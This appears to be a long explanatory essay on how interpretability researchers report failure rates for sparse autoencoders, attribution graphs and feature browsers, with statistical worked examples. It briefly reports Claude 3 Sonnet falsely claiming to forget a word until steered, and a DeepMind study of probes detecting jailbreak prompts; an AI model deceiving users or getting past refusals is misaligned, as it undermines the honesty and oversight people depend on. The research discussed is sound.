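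Labeling latents is harder than the finished diagrams suggest. Ameisen and colleagues checked their labels on two-digit addition, where they could chart a latent's activity for every pair of numbers, and found numerous mistakes. For example, they had labeled one latent as representing any sum ending in 5, when it actually represented adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They expect labels to be worse for something as fuzzy as refusal. They also tried to automate the grouping of latents but found no method good enough, and they leave readers to judge whether the groups are sensible.

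The interventions are a real check, and Lindsey's team sensibly fixed the labels and groups before measuring any effects. But the test is more lenient than it looks. The researchers typically try several ranges of layers and use the one with the largest effect. Their technique also holds activations at the altered values up to a chosen layer, so effects on other latents before that layer match the graph automatically. Lindsey and colleagues point this out, and treat changes in the model's output as the most important evidence.

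The real model sometimes doesn't behave as the graph predicts. Haiku declines to say which sport the fictional Michael Batkin plays, and the graph suggested that latents for unknown names help cause this. Activating those latents should therefore have made Haiku decline the same question about Michael Jordan, but Haiku didn't decline at any strength that left the model working. Lindsey and colleagues disclose this result and say that such failures were uncommon in their case studies, but they don't report how many interventions they ran or how many failed.

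### The prompts on which tracing fails

Lindsey's team lists six situations in which the method gives no insight:

1. The reasoning is spread over sentences or paragraphs, so no single output token is the one to explain.
2. The prompt is longer than about a hundred tokens.
3. The model takes many internal steps, and the tracing loses information at each one.
4. The prompt contains obscure names or disguised wording, so error nodes dominate the graph.
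5. The question is why the model did *not* do something, which may depend on latents that stayed inactive and so don't appear.
6. The model copies its answer from earlier in the prompt.

These cases are not rare. A hundred tokens is about a paragraph, and most chatbot conversations are much longer. Someone trying to disguise a dangerous request will create the fourth situation, and an investigator who wants to know why a model failed to refuse such a request is in the fifth.

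Several of the failures come from frozen attention. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, and it correctly chose option B, 1945. In the graph, the answer came from latents that respond to text following "(b)". The graph didn't show how Haiku knew that 1945 was correct, because that knowledge affected the answer by directing attention to option B. They found three "correct answer" latents by investigating separately, but could only guess at the rest of the mechanism.

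Lindsey and colleagues say they focused on prompts simple enough to avoid the problems with error nodes. If the one-in-four success rate is for prompts like those, the rate for ordinary conversations is probably lower.

### What "about a quarter" leaves out

Neither the quarter nor the figure of about half for poems with planned-word latents comes with a count. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for the uncertainty in a proportion, shows how much the count matters. If a share *p* of *n* prompts succeeded, the 95% interval is

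$$\frac{p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

The counts below are hypothetical, but all of them fit what Lindsey and colleagues reported.

| Possible count | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 20 prompts | 25% | 11.2–46.9% |
| 25 of 100 prompts | 25% | 17.5–34.3% |
| 4 of 8 poems | 50% | 21.5–78.5% |
| 20 of 40 poems | 50% | 35.2–64.8% |

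The count matters little for an existence claim but a lot to anyone who hopes to use the method. Suppose an auditor wants to trace five suspicious answers. With a success rate of 25%, the chance of learning nothing from any of them is 0.75⁵, or about 24%. At the low and high ends of the interval for 20 prompts, that chance is 55% and 4%, respectively. These figures assume that failures are independent, but five answers from the same long conversation would probably fail together.

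The intervals also assume that the researchers chose the prompts at random, and a bigger sample wouldn't correct for a biased choice. The rate overstates how often the method works if they mostly tried prompts they expected it to work on, and could understate it if they were looking for the method's limits.

The figure also depends on what Lindsey and colleagues counted as "satisfying". They write that a trained person can sometimes spot the key mechanisms in under ten minutes, and that when the method works, the overall picture is usually clear within one or two hours. They don't say how long they persisted before calling a prompt a failure. They may have counted a correct but boring graph as a failure, or a neat explanation as a success before testing it with any intervention, so it's unclear whether a stricter definition would raise or lower the figure.

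When researchers find no planned-word latents for a poem, the result is ambiguous, because the dictionary may lack them. They could partly settle this by checking whether the dictionary has a latent for the rhyme word that activates in other texts. If it does, and that latent was inactive before the line began, that is some evidence that the model improvised. If it doesn't, the poem should count as inconclusive.

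No developer appears to have published a comparable rate for a newer frontier model. In a review of replications on small open models, Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and their co-authors report that other groups reproduced many of the original findings, but that "in many cases" error nodes are too prevalent for researchers to trace the important circuits. People had by then generated more than 7,000 attribution graphs on Neuronpedia, a public website for interpretability tools, but they don't report what share of those graphs were useful.

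### Scores for a whole graph

The simplest measure that doesn't depend on subjective judgment is how often the replacement model's most likely next token matches the original model's. This test leaves out error nodes and frozen attention because including them would guarantee a perfect match. The methods paper reports a 50% match rate on this test for the small research model, not Haiku.

Two other scores measure how much of a particular graph consists of error nodes. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, describe them clearly. Completeness is the share of the input to each node that comes from latents or prompt tokens, averaged with more weight on nodes that influence the output more. Replacement is the share of the influence on the output that can be traced all the way back to the prompt without starting at an error node. If *I*ₜ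 is the influence of node *t* on the output and *e*ₜ is the share of its input that comes from error nodes, then

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\sum_t I_t\,(1-e_t)}{\sum_t I_t} \qquad\qquad \text{replacement} = \frac{\text{influence from prompt tokens}}{\text{influence from prompt tokens and error nodes}}$$

Suppose a graph is a chain of three steps, and at each step 20% of the input comes from an error node. Completeness is 0.8, but replacement is 0.8³, or about 0.51, because the losses compound.

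Real graphs behave in much the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare two graphs for one prompt, each built with 10 million latents, the largest dictionary size for the research model. The cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. Ordinary transcoders, whose latents each write to a single layer, scored 0.78 and 0.37. Their graph is almost as complete but explains far less of the path from input to output. Ordinary transcoders also tend to produce longer chains. On another prompt, their chains averaged 3.7 steps, compared with 2.3 for the cross-layer transcoder. A developer that reported only completeness would hide the gap in replacement scores.

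Pruning also lowers the scores, because whatever the researchers remove counts as error. On one acronym prompt, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness of 0.87. The default threshold left 55 nodes and a completeness of 0.70, and a stricter one left 27 nodes and a completeness of 0.58. Reports should therefore state the pruning threshold with each score. None of these values comes from the 30-million-latent dictionary used in the Haiku case studies.

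High scores also don't guarantee that the replacement model works like the original. Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes inside both models and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. Neither score drops when a graph leaves out attention, so the graph for the question about the war could have had no error nodes and still failed to explain the answer.

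### Whether automation makes failure rates cheap

Measuring a proper failure rate takes a lot of labour, which is the obvious excuse for not reporting one. At one or two hours per graph, one researcher would need several weeks to get through a hundred prompts, though language models have greatly reduced part of this work.

In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) used GPT-5 mini to label the latents in graphs for Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, and group them into supernodes. This cost about $0.05 for a graph with 40 to 80 latents and $0.60 for one with about 585. On 15 graphs that people had already annotated, GPT-5 mini's supernodes got automated interpretability scores roughly as high as, or higher than, those of the human ones.

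They then wrote 100 questions like the one about Dallas, half about US states and half about countries, and checked whether the annotations included a group for the intermediate place. The annotations included one in 97 cases. In two others, the right latents were in the graph but GPT-5 mini missed them, and in the last, the pruned graph didn't contain them.

This is a good way to report a result, because it separates failures of the annotator from failures of the graph. But the 97% isn't comparable with Anthropic's figure of a quarter, because the prompts were short and of a type that researchers had studied by hand, and Patel and colleagues knew which step to look for. When they tried arithmetic, the labels were too coarse to capture the structure earlier work had found.

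Their other experiment is closer to what a developer would need. They annotated graphs for 1,000 snippets from Wikipedia, had GPT-5.4 rate how interesting each graph was, and read the ten it rated highest. They found two interesting. In one, the text described a highway following "the North", and latents about rivers were active as Gemma continued with "Fork", although the text had not mentioned water.

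Nobody read the 990 rejected graphs, so the true success rate could be higher than two in a thousand. To estimate it, the researchers would also have to read a random sample of the rejects. If they read 30 and found nothing interesting, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than one in ten of the rejects was interesting.

Automation doesn't remove the subjective choices. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) groups neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct by which input tokens they respond to and which outputs they promote, and uses a language model to describe each group. A person still picks the number of groups (64 for the state capitals). The automated descriptions of what a group responds to scored about the same as an expert's (0.774 against 0.779), and those of the group's effects scored higher (0.812 against 0.648). However, each automated description was the best of 20 attempts.

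The groups did have sensible effects. Switching off the "Dallas Texas" group cut the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. But Arora and colleagues were testing whether their pipeline could recover a circuit that people already understood, which is easier than finding an unknown one.

Birardi and Paulo come closest to measuring a systematic failure rate. They group latents automatically in Gemma-2-2B, then test the groups by trying to switch the model's answer. For instance, they suppress the latents for one state, amplify those for another, and count a success if the new state's capital appears in the output. They compare the results with two baselines, one using random latents and the other using the most influential latents in the graph regardless of their labels.

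| Type of question | Swaps tried | Labeled groups | Random latents | Most influential latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a US state | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Author of a book | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Founder of a company | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| First name of a painter | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The success rates are on the high side because Birardi and Paulo tried several combinations of groups and several strengths for each swap and kept the best result. They also searched for good strengths for the baselines, so the large gaps between the method and the baselines are still convincing. Pooling all 2,762 swaps would give a success rate of about 70% and hide how badly the method did on painters. Birardi and Paulo developed the method on state capitals, so the other three rows are the fairer test.

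Annotation is therefore no longer much of an obstacle, at least for small models. Annotating 1,000 graphs at these prices would cost between $50 and $600, not counting the dictionary or the interventions. The main difficulty is still deciding what counts as success when nobody knows in advance what the model is doing, although this is easy if each question has a known intermediate step.

### A format for reporting failures

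A developer should choose all its prompts before tracing any of them. It could draw 100 at random from a public collection of conversations and add separate sets for behaviours it wants to make claims about, such as poems or refusals. Ameisen and colleagues already used randomly sampled prompts to test their replacement model's predictions, so this would not be new to them. The developer should also say how it picks the output token to explain in each response, because choosing an easy token can make tracing look successful on a hard prompt.

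Another researcher should be able to apply the success criterion. For example, a trace might count as successful if a researcher can state a mechanism within two hours, write down how an intervention should change the output, and then observe that change using a strength and range of layers chosen beforehand. A separate column can record whether the mechanism is interesting.

Every prompt then goes into the first row of the table that fits it. The numbers here are invented:

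| Outcome | Prompts |
|---|---|
| Too long to trace | 12 |
| Error nodes dominate the graph | 21 |
| The deciding step is in the attention patterns | 17 |
| No clear mechanism within two hours | 19 |
| Clear mechanism, but the intervention contradicted it | 4 |
| Clear mechanism, and the intervention confirmed it | 27 |
| Total | 100 |

The table shows that the method succeeded on 27% of all prompts, or 31% of those short enough to trace. It also shows that when the researchers proposed a mechanism, it survived testing in 27 of 31 cases, which "about a quarter" leaves out. The developer would also need to state a cut-off for the second row, such as a replacement score below 0.3. The third and fourth rows depend more on judgement, so two people should sort some of the prompts independently and report how often they agreed.

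## Negative results and missing comparisons

A table of failures is useful only if teams report their failures in it. Suppose a team tries steering with twenty latents, gets the expected behaviour from three, and publishes only those three. If a reader assumes these were the only attempts, the 95% Wilson interval for the success rate is 44% to 100%. With all twenty attempts included, it is 5% to 36%. The two ranges don't overlap, so the paper can mislead readers about the success rate even if every sentence in it is true.

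The damage is clearer when we compare the theory that steering works on 80% of latents with the theory that it works on 15%.

| What the reader knows | Probability if 80% work | Probability if 15% work | What the reader should conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three latents chosen in advance all worked | 51% | 0.3% | About 150 to 1 in favour of 80% |
| At least three of twenty worked | Almost 100% | 60% | About 1.7 to 1 in favour of 80% |
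| Exactly three of twenty worked | Less than one in a billion | 24% | 15%, overwhelmingly |

The published examples look like the first row, but they only support the conclusion in the second.

Three successes in twenty attempts can also come from latents that do nothing relevant. Suppose the team tries five strengths on each latent, and steering with a useless latent produces text that looks on-topic 3% of the time. Then 1 − 0.97⁵, or about 14%, of useless latents will seem to work at some strength, which gives about three apparent successes in twenty attempts. Ordinary variation wouldn't make a model call itself the Golden Gate Bridge, but it can easily make a reply seem slightly more honest or more flattering.

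### Which failures are worth reporting

Cases where steering a latent has no effect are the most obvious failures to count, because the label may describe what activates the latent but does not describe what the latent does.

Side effects are easier to leave out, because a steered model may still talk about the right subject while getting worse at everything else. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for steering methods, cites several studies in which SAEs and other methods improved control over the model but weakened its other abilities. Templeton and colleagues disclose that when they set a latent for hatred and slurs to twenty times its maximum, Sonnet alternated between racist abuse and condemning itself for it, which they found unnerving. They don't measure how much steering harmed Sonnet's general performance.

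When a simpler method does as well as a complicated one, that is a negative result for the complicated one. For example, Arora and colleagues found that plain neurons are as sparse as SAE latents, which bears on whether anyone needs to train a dictionary. If a one-line prompt produces the same behaviour as steering, the steering may still support a claim about the latent, but it isn't a useful new way to control the model.

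Researchers should also report the variants they abandoned. If they try six training methods and publish only the best, luck probably inflated its score. An abandoned variant can also reveal a fault in the measurements, as one did for Sonnet.

### The failures in the Sonnet paper

Templeton and colleagues tried an alternative sparsity penalty to fix shrinkage, but abandoned it. They based it on tanh, which levels off at 1, so making a strong activation stronger barely increases the penalty. It improved their proxy measures but made the latents less interpretable.

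The team deserves credit for reporting the tanh result, because it counts against their own approach. They chose the dictionary size and training length by minimising a proxy loss, on the grounds that a low loss tended to go with interpretable latents. The tanh experiment shows that proxies can improve while interpretability gets worse. The paper leaves out which proxies improved, by how much, and how the team measured the loss of interpretability, so readers can't judge how serious the problem is.

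Their other disclosed failures concern a rival method that needs no dictionary. A researcher takes one or two prompts that involve a concept and one or two that don't, averages the model's activations over each group, and subtracts:

$$\mathbf{v} = \frac{1}{n_+}\sum \mathbf{x}_+ \;-\; \frac{1}{n_-}\sum \mathbf{x}_-$$

Adding a multiple of **v** to the activations should then steer the model towards the concept. The Sonnet team built such vectors for seven concepts, mostly from the same prompts they used to find the latents, and adjusted the multiple by hand to the nearest 0.1. The vectors worked about as well as latents for gender bias and agreement, but failed for secrecy, sycophancy, code errors, self-improving AI and making methamphetamine.

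All seven were concepts on which a latent had already worked, so half of the comparison is missing:

| | Vector worked | Vector failed |
|---|---|---|
| Latent worked | 2 | 5 |
| Latent failed | Not tested | Not tested |

If there were also five concepts on which only the vector worked, the two methods would be level.

The vectors also had very little data. If incidental differences between prompts add noise of size σ to each activation vector, the noise in **v** has size

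$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_+}+\frac{1}{n_-}}$$

That is 1.41σ with one prompt on each side and 0.14σ with a hundred. The dictionary had already learned its directions from a huge amount of text.

The comparison put the vectors at a disadvantage, so it wasn't a fair test of which method steers better. It was a reasonable test of a narrower question, what a researcher who already has a dictionary can do with a couple of prompts. The team accepts this and leaves a rigorous comparison to future work. The paper also lacks a comparison with the simplest alternative, asking Sonnet in plain English to talk like a bridge.

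### Casper's ten predictions

On 5 May 2024, sixteen days before the Sonnet paper came out, the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper published ten predictions about what Anthropic's next SAE paper would contain. The Manifold prediction market page *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen* reproduces them in full. The last column below gives Casper's own verdicts after reading the paper.

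| Prediction | Probability | Done? |
|---|---|---|
| People look at what activates latents and judge whether it seems coherent | 99% | Yes |
| Steering with hand-picked latents | 95% | Yes |
| A hand-picked proof of concept for a useful type of task | 80% | Yes |
| Fine-tuning through the SAE that beats standard cheap methods | 20% | No |
| Showing that a model loses unforeseen abilities when it runs through its SAE | 20% | No |
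| Finding and fixing a harmful behaviour that was in the SAE's training data | 25% | No |
| Finding and fixing a new bug that was not in that data | 5% | No |
| Using the SAE to flag anomalous inputs without training on examples | 15% | No |
| Adversarial training that perturbs the latents | 10% | No |
| Arbitrary edits to the model, not chosen to suit the latents | 5% | No |

Casper gave the paper 1 − *p* points for doing something predicted with probability *p*, and −*p* points for not doing it. The total is the number of items done minus the number expected:

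$$3 - (0.99 + 0.95 + 0.80 + 0.20 + 0.20 + 0.25 + 0.05 + 0.15 + 0.10 + 0.05) = 3 - 3.74 = -0.74$$

Casper concluded that the paper had fallen short of expectations, but the score is weak evidence for this. If the predictions were independent, Casper's probabilities implied about a one-in-three chance that none of the last seven would happen. Whether the score is positive or negative also depends on one debatable judgement about the paper's safety experiments. In one of them, Sonnet falsely claimed to forget a word when asked, and the team got a truthful answer by amplifying a latent for internal conflict. Casper counted the experiments towards the third prediction but not the sixth, because they had not beaten any other way of fixing the behaviour. Counting them towards the sixth as well would have raised the score to +0.26.

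The complaint behind Casper's score is much stronger than the score itself. Casper argued that the paper relied on demonstrations where the method was bound to look good, and never tested SAEs against other techniques on a practical task. A competitive test would take a list of edits chosen by someone else and try to make each one with latents and with ordinary fine-tuning. A reader can't tell from the seven "no" verdicts whether an experiment failed or nobody ran it.

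Defenders replied that it was important to learn whether the method worked on a large model, and that outsiders could run many of the other experiments but not that one. This is a fair defence of the paper's priorities, though outsiders can't run the competitive tests on Sonnet either. Others noted that the team had been frank about the work's limits. Templeton and colleagues write that their work does not show that any latents are useful for safety, and that they steered Sonnet to test what latents do, not to find the best way to control it. Casper accepted that the team was candid, but thought its broader claims encouraged people to believe that the problem was nearly solved. He also began to suspect that the research was motivated more by publicity than by safety. Missing baselines are poor evidence of motive, since well-intentioned researchers often omit them too.

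The Manifold question was whether anyone would publicly achieve at least eight of the ten within about a year, on a model roughly as good as Sonnet. It resolved "no" in June 2025. The person who ran it presumed that the threshold had not been reached and invited objections, rather than searching systematically. A "no" is also consistent with as many as seven having been achieved.

### Google DeepMind's test

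In 2025, Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared SAEs with simpler tools and reported that the SAEs did worse. The researchers reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to help with ambitious safety goals, they should already do something useful that simpler tools couldn't. They tested how well each method detected harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts that contained a jailbreak, which is text designed to get around a model's refusals.

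The baseline was a linear probe, which weights every number in the activation vector and adds them up. Its rival used only *k* of the SAE's latents:

$$\text{linear probe: } \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} + b \qquad\qquad \text{sparse SAE probe: } \sum_{i \in S} w_i f_i(\mathbf{x}) + b, \quad |S| = k$$

The researchers trained both probes on 4,046 labeled prompts, using activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, and tested them on 3,850 prompts from different datasets with different jailbreaks. Some harmless test prompts were made to look harmful, for example by asking the model only to repeat a dangerous request in capital letters. The researchers expected the SAE probe to do better on these unfamiliar datasets, because a probe with only a few meaningful latents should be less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training data.

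The linear probe instead generalized better, with an AUROC of 1.0 in training and 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. An SAE probe using a single latent couldn't fit even the training set. With about 20 latents, the SAE probe fitted the training set and did well on similar prompts, but was distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

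The team also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction to test whether the SAE was losing information. On unfamiliar prompts, AUROC fell by 0.048 with the original SAE, from 0.999 to about 0.951, and by 0.039 with the one trained further on chats. The larger drop means that the probe ranks a harmless prompt above a harmful one in about 1 in 20 pairs instead of 1 in 1,000. On the training prompts, AUROC fell by only about 0.001, so a developer that tested only on familiar data would have missed the problem.

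SAEs did help reveal a flaw in the dataset. A latent for question marks separated the harmful prompts from the harmless ones, because only the harmless set contained questions. The researchers fixed this before the final comparison, which also helped the linear probe and so biased the comparison slightly against SAEs. They add that other researchers had found similar flaws with simpler methods.

The test has a weakness that mirrors the one in the Sonnet appendix, because the linear probe reached 0.999 and the SAE probe could hardly have won. But Smith and colleagues didn't know this when they chose the task, and they would have counted a close second as encouraging. They also admit that harmful intent may not be a simple concept, so even a perfect SAE might not isolate it. They call their own result disheartening but say it would not have changed their course without other groups' negative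 results on probing, unlearning and steering. Other evidence favored SAEs, including a slight advantage when Anthropic researchers tried to detect misuse of biology.

The team decided to give fundamental SAE research a lower priority and work on other things, such as comparing models before and after training. They said SAEs were still useful, but that the field had probably over-invested in them. They published this as informal notes because they didn't think it would make a good paper.

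In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, a member of the team, says that SAEs are "actually pretty great" at suggesting hypotheses nobody expected, but do worse than simple methods when researchers already know which concept they want. The Sonnet team took a similar view in 2024, when they expected latents to be useful mainly for revealing concepts nobody had thought to look for, so the two companies disagree less than the headlines suggest. However, most of the demonstrations that made SAEs famous involved concepts that people could easily have named in advance.

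### A rematch on steering

Smith and colleagues cite the steering result from *AxBench*, in which simple baselines beat SAEs on Gemma 2 and plain prompting beat every other method. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, offer a partial rebuttal. They labeled latents with the tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They matched each tag to the latents that tracked it best, judged by specificity and sensitivity together, and kept the top 50 matches for each site. They also chose one of 20 steering strengths for each latent, whereas they say *AxBench* used the same strength for all.

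On several sites, the chosen latents steered about as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. Prompting still outperformed both, and it scored higher with these labels than with the public ones, so part of the improvement may come from simpler concepts.

The two results are compatible. Jørgensen and Hansen also tested 100 randomly chosen latents with their public labels, and these performed roughly as poorly as *AxBench* had reported. Typical latents steer badly, even though the best ones steer well. A paper that shows only the best ones, without saying how they were chosen, gives readers the false impression that typical latents steer well. Finding the best latents also requires labeled data, and not needing labels was supposed to be the SAE's advantage.

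### What is known about closed models

Both comparisons used Gemma, whose weights are public, so they don't show how SAEs would fare against probes or prompts on Claude, GPT or Google's own Gemini. A larger model might have cleaner concepts, or its dictionary might miss more of them. Developers who already have a dictionary could find out easily, because a linear probe takes very little computing and a prompt takes almost none.

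Negative results on closed models exist, but they tend to be small and scattered. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues reported, among their successes, a failed attempt to make Claude 3.5 Haiku decline a question about Michael Jordan. Other negative results appear in informal updates. Anthropic's interpretability team warns that its May 2026 update includes minor points the team is "unlikely to ever write a paper about", and Anthropic's June update carries the same warning. The May update has a post on predicting which latents will steer a model's behaviour, which suggests that some do not.

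These updates are much better than silence, and a team that had to write a full paper about every failure would report very few of them. But few readers of the original paper are likely to see the corrections. An update two months after the Sonnet paper reported that three of the model's four showcase latents did not activate on most passages about their subjects. The paper itself leaves the matter to future work.

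## What a public feature browser lets an outsider check

Outsiders can look for failures themselves if the developer has published a feature browser, a set of web pages showing text on which each latent activates. Anthropic published one with the Claude 3 Sonnet paper in 2024 and another with the circuit-tracing papers in 2025. OpenAI's 2024 announcement of its dictionary, *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4*, links to a third.

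| | Claude 3 Sonnet pages | Claude 3.5 Haiku pages | GPT-4 viewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latents shown | Those discussed in the paper, about 90 listed in an appendix on safety, and a map of neighbouring latents | Thousands in the case-study graphs, plus a random sample of 50 | 65,536 of about 16 million |
| How chosen | Mostly by the authors' searches | By influence on prompts the authors picked; the 50 at random from certain layers | The viewer's notice gives no rule |
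| Text used | The Pile without its Books3 part, and Common Crawl; no chats in Claude's format | Common Corpus, the Pile without books, and two collections of chats | The Pile without five of its parts |
| Where to find it | The May 2026 version of the paper still sends readers to the pages | Built into the paper's web page | Linked from OpenAI's announcement and paper |

All of these text sources are public, so none of the browsers shows the model's private training data. Each company hosts its own browser, and a linked page may later change or stop working, so anyone who bases a claim on one should save dated copies.

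### What the three browsers contain

The Sonnet paper prints about five of the top passages for most latents it names, and clicking on a latent's number opens a larger random set. The pages also have images, but Templeton and colleagues chose these by hand, mainly from Wikimedia Commons, so readers can't use them to estimate how often a latent responds to something.

An outsider can use these pages to check labels against the printed passages. The main text calls latent 34M/25499719 "Developing biological weapons", while the appendix calls it "Discussion of the threat of biological weapons". The appendix's description is much less alarming and fits the passages better, since they read like general warnings about what terrorists might do. The "Treacherous turns" label borrows a term for an AI that behaves well until it is strong enough to misbehave, but the passages under it are about companies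 that add advertisements once they dominate a market and prosecutors who go back on their word.

The pages are much less useful for judging the dictionary as a whole, because a visitor mostly sees latents the researchers searched for. The earlier *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) linked to a browser of all the latents found in a one-layer model.

The 2025 work fixed part of this. Ameisen and colleagues show "50 randomly sampled features from assorted layers of each model", meaning Haiku and their small research model. For Haiku, the layers are the first, one in the middle and the last. Unfortunately, the first and last are probably the easiest to interpret. According to the same paper, the easiest features to label are those that respond to particular tokens, which are common in early layers, and those that promote particular tokens, which are common in late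 ones.

Suppose a model has 30 layers, each with the same number of latents, and people can interpret 90% of the latents in the first and last layers but only half of those in the layers between. A sample drawn equally from the first, middle and last layers would suggest that 77% of the model's latents are interpretable, when the true share is 53%. Readers should therefore report the results for the three layers separately.

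The interactive graphs let a reader check how the researchers grouped latents. One group in a graph for the research model contains latents for Michael Jordan and other celebrities, but one of those latents activates more strongly on the word "synergy" than on Jordan's name. Ameisen and colleagues point this out themselves, and a reader can hover over the other groups to look for similar cases. The full graphs also include latents that the simplified diagrams leave out, but not those that pruning removed.

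OpenAI's viewer highlights some latents on its homepage, but it also has an "I'm feeling lucky" button that opens one at random. The software developer Willison (2024) tried the button on the day of the announcement and described the results in *Extracting Concepts from GPT-4*. The most interesting was latent 5140, which seemed to respond to three unrelated things: divine approval, patients telling their doctors what medicines they take, and reports sent to the Admiralty. This is consistent with Gao and colleagues' statement that many of the latents' random activations don't yet fit a single concept, especially in GPT-4.

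The viewer covers only about 0.4% of the dictionary. If OpenAI took the first 65,536 latents by number, they are probably as good as a random sample, because a latent's number has no obvious connection with its meaning. If someone filtered them first, they could be much easier to interpret than the rest.

### Turning a browser into evidence

Browsing features gives only an impression of what they represent, and people are good at finding a theme in any set of passages. A generous reader could label latent 5140 "telling someone in authority". OpenAI labels one of its showcase latents "phrases relating to things (especially humans) being flawed", but one of the five passages printed for it praises human eyesight ("What perfection!"). A label that mentioned both perfection and imperfection might fit better.

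The remedy is to test each label on passages that its author hasn't seen:

1. Decide which latents the result will describe, and draw 50 of them with a random number generator. Keep every one, including those that make no sense.
2. For each latent, copy twenty passages covering both strong and weak activations, and split them at random into two halves. One person writes a label from the first half without seeing the second.
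3. Mix the second half with ten passages from other latents' pages, including a few on similar subjects. Two raters who have seen none of this work separately and mark which of the twenty passages fit the label. Don't tell them how many should.
4. Count a label as a success if the rater gets at least 16 of the 20 right. A rater who guessed would reach that about 0.6% of the time.
5. Report how often the raters agreed, settle the disagreements, and give the final share with an interval.

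A few of the borrowed passages may activate the latent too, which makes the test slightly too strict. Without some passages on similar subjects, the test would be too easy, because almost any label that mentions bridges can separate passages about bridges from passages about tax law.

Suppose both raters pass 32 latents and fail 12, while one rater passes four of the other six and the other rater passes the remaining two. They agree on 88% of the latents, and Cohen's κ is about 0.71. After discussion they pass three of those six, which brings the total to 35 of 50, or 70%. The Wilson interval, used earlier for circuit tracing, is 56–81%. This supports the claim that most of the dictionary's latents are interpretable, but the true share could plausibly be three fifths or four fifths.

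A perfect score leaves room for doubt as well. If a share *p* of the latents can't be interpreted, the chance of seeing no failures in 50 is (1 − *p*)⁵⁰. Setting that to 5% gives the largest failure rate that a perfect score can't rule out with 95% confidence:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/50} \approx 5.8\%$$

In a dictionary of 30 million latents, about 1.7 million could still be uninterpretable.

A bigger sample narrows the interval. If raters passed 70% of 1,000 latents, the interval would be 67–73%. A patient outsider could rate that many in the GPT-4 viewer, but Haiku's random sample has only 50. The interval accounts only for sampling error, not for lenient raters, an unrepresentative choice of layers, or the 99.6% of GPT-4's latents that aren't in the viewer.

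Readers can't apply the first step to Sonnet's dictionary using the latents linked in the paper. They could still sample 50 of the roughly 90 latents in the safety appendix, most of which have descriptions written by Claude. That would let them estimate how accurate those descriptions are, but not how many of Sonnet's latents are interpretable.

### Questions that the pages can't answer

A visitor to any of these browsers sees only text that the developer has run through the model. The top passages for Sonnet's "sycophantic praise" latent sound like film dialogue, with characters flattering masters and emperors (one toasts "the honest, greatest, and most popular Emperor Nero"). A safety researcher would want to know whether the latent is active when Sonnet tells a user that a bad poem is wonderful. The visitor can't type in such a conversation, and the text collection contains none in the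 format Sonnet uses. The 2025 pages are better in this respect because they include chats.

The pages also can't show how sensitive a latent is, meaning how often it activates on text about its subject. A thousand neuroscience passages that activate the brain sciences latent wouldn't reveal that it is inactive on most text about brains.

Text examples also provide little evidence of a latent's causal effects. Haiku's pages add the output tokens that each latent most directly promotes or suppresses. These tokens are a useful clue, particularly in later layers, but they are based on the latent's direct connection to the output and leave out any effect that passes through other parts of the model. Gao and colleagues refer readers to OpenAI's viewer for the effects of removing latents, although their paper's measurements of those effects come from GPT-2 small. Readers can see the effects of steering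 Sonnet only in the demonstrations that Anthropic chose to publish.

Sometimes a paper's finding depends on the missing latent. Templeton and colleagues asked which latent did most to make Sonnet begin its answer "I cannot" when a user wanted to know how to make methamphetamine. They describe it as a general harm-related latent, active on text about drugs, credit-card theft, slurs, violence and abuse. But they don't link to its examples, which they call "rather unpleasant". A reader therefore can't check whether the latent is general or mostly responds to drugs, and the answer would change what the experiment shows about how Sonnet refuses.

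The team didn't apply this policy consistently. It kept the examples for its most hateful latents out of the main text but linked to them in the appendix, with a warning. The appendix also lists a latent, 1M/954062, for mentions of harm and abuse, including drug-related harm and credit card theft. This may well be the withheld latent, but the paper doesn't say so.

### What readers can do with an open model

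Neuronpedia, the interpretability website where people made the 7,000 attribution graphs, has pages much like the developers' own. Its page for one latent in Pythia-70M, a tiny open model, labels the latent "references to software licenses and usage permissions" and names the language model that wrote the label. The page also shows that its examples come from 32,768 passages of 128 tokens each, or about 4.2 million tokens, so a reader can tell that a latent active once in ten million tokens might have no examples.

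The site also lets readers type in their own text. To test the licence label, someone could write twenty passages in advance, including a licence in French, a joke about licences and a tenancy agreement, then count how many activate the latent to measure its sensitivity. *Announcing Neuronpedia* calls the feature "a weak form of red teaming", a deliberate attempt to make the label fail, and suggests that language models such as GPT-4 could help. A person typing one passage at a time will miss many cases where the label fails.

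Readers can steer some of the models too, and try random latents that a paper would never mention. For Gemma-2-2B and a few other small models, they can also trace their own prompts. In their review of replications, Lindsey and colleagues encourage this and note that readers don't need their own computing equipment. Small models do less, however, and the same review says that the behaviours and mechanisms found in them are often less exciting than those in Haiku.

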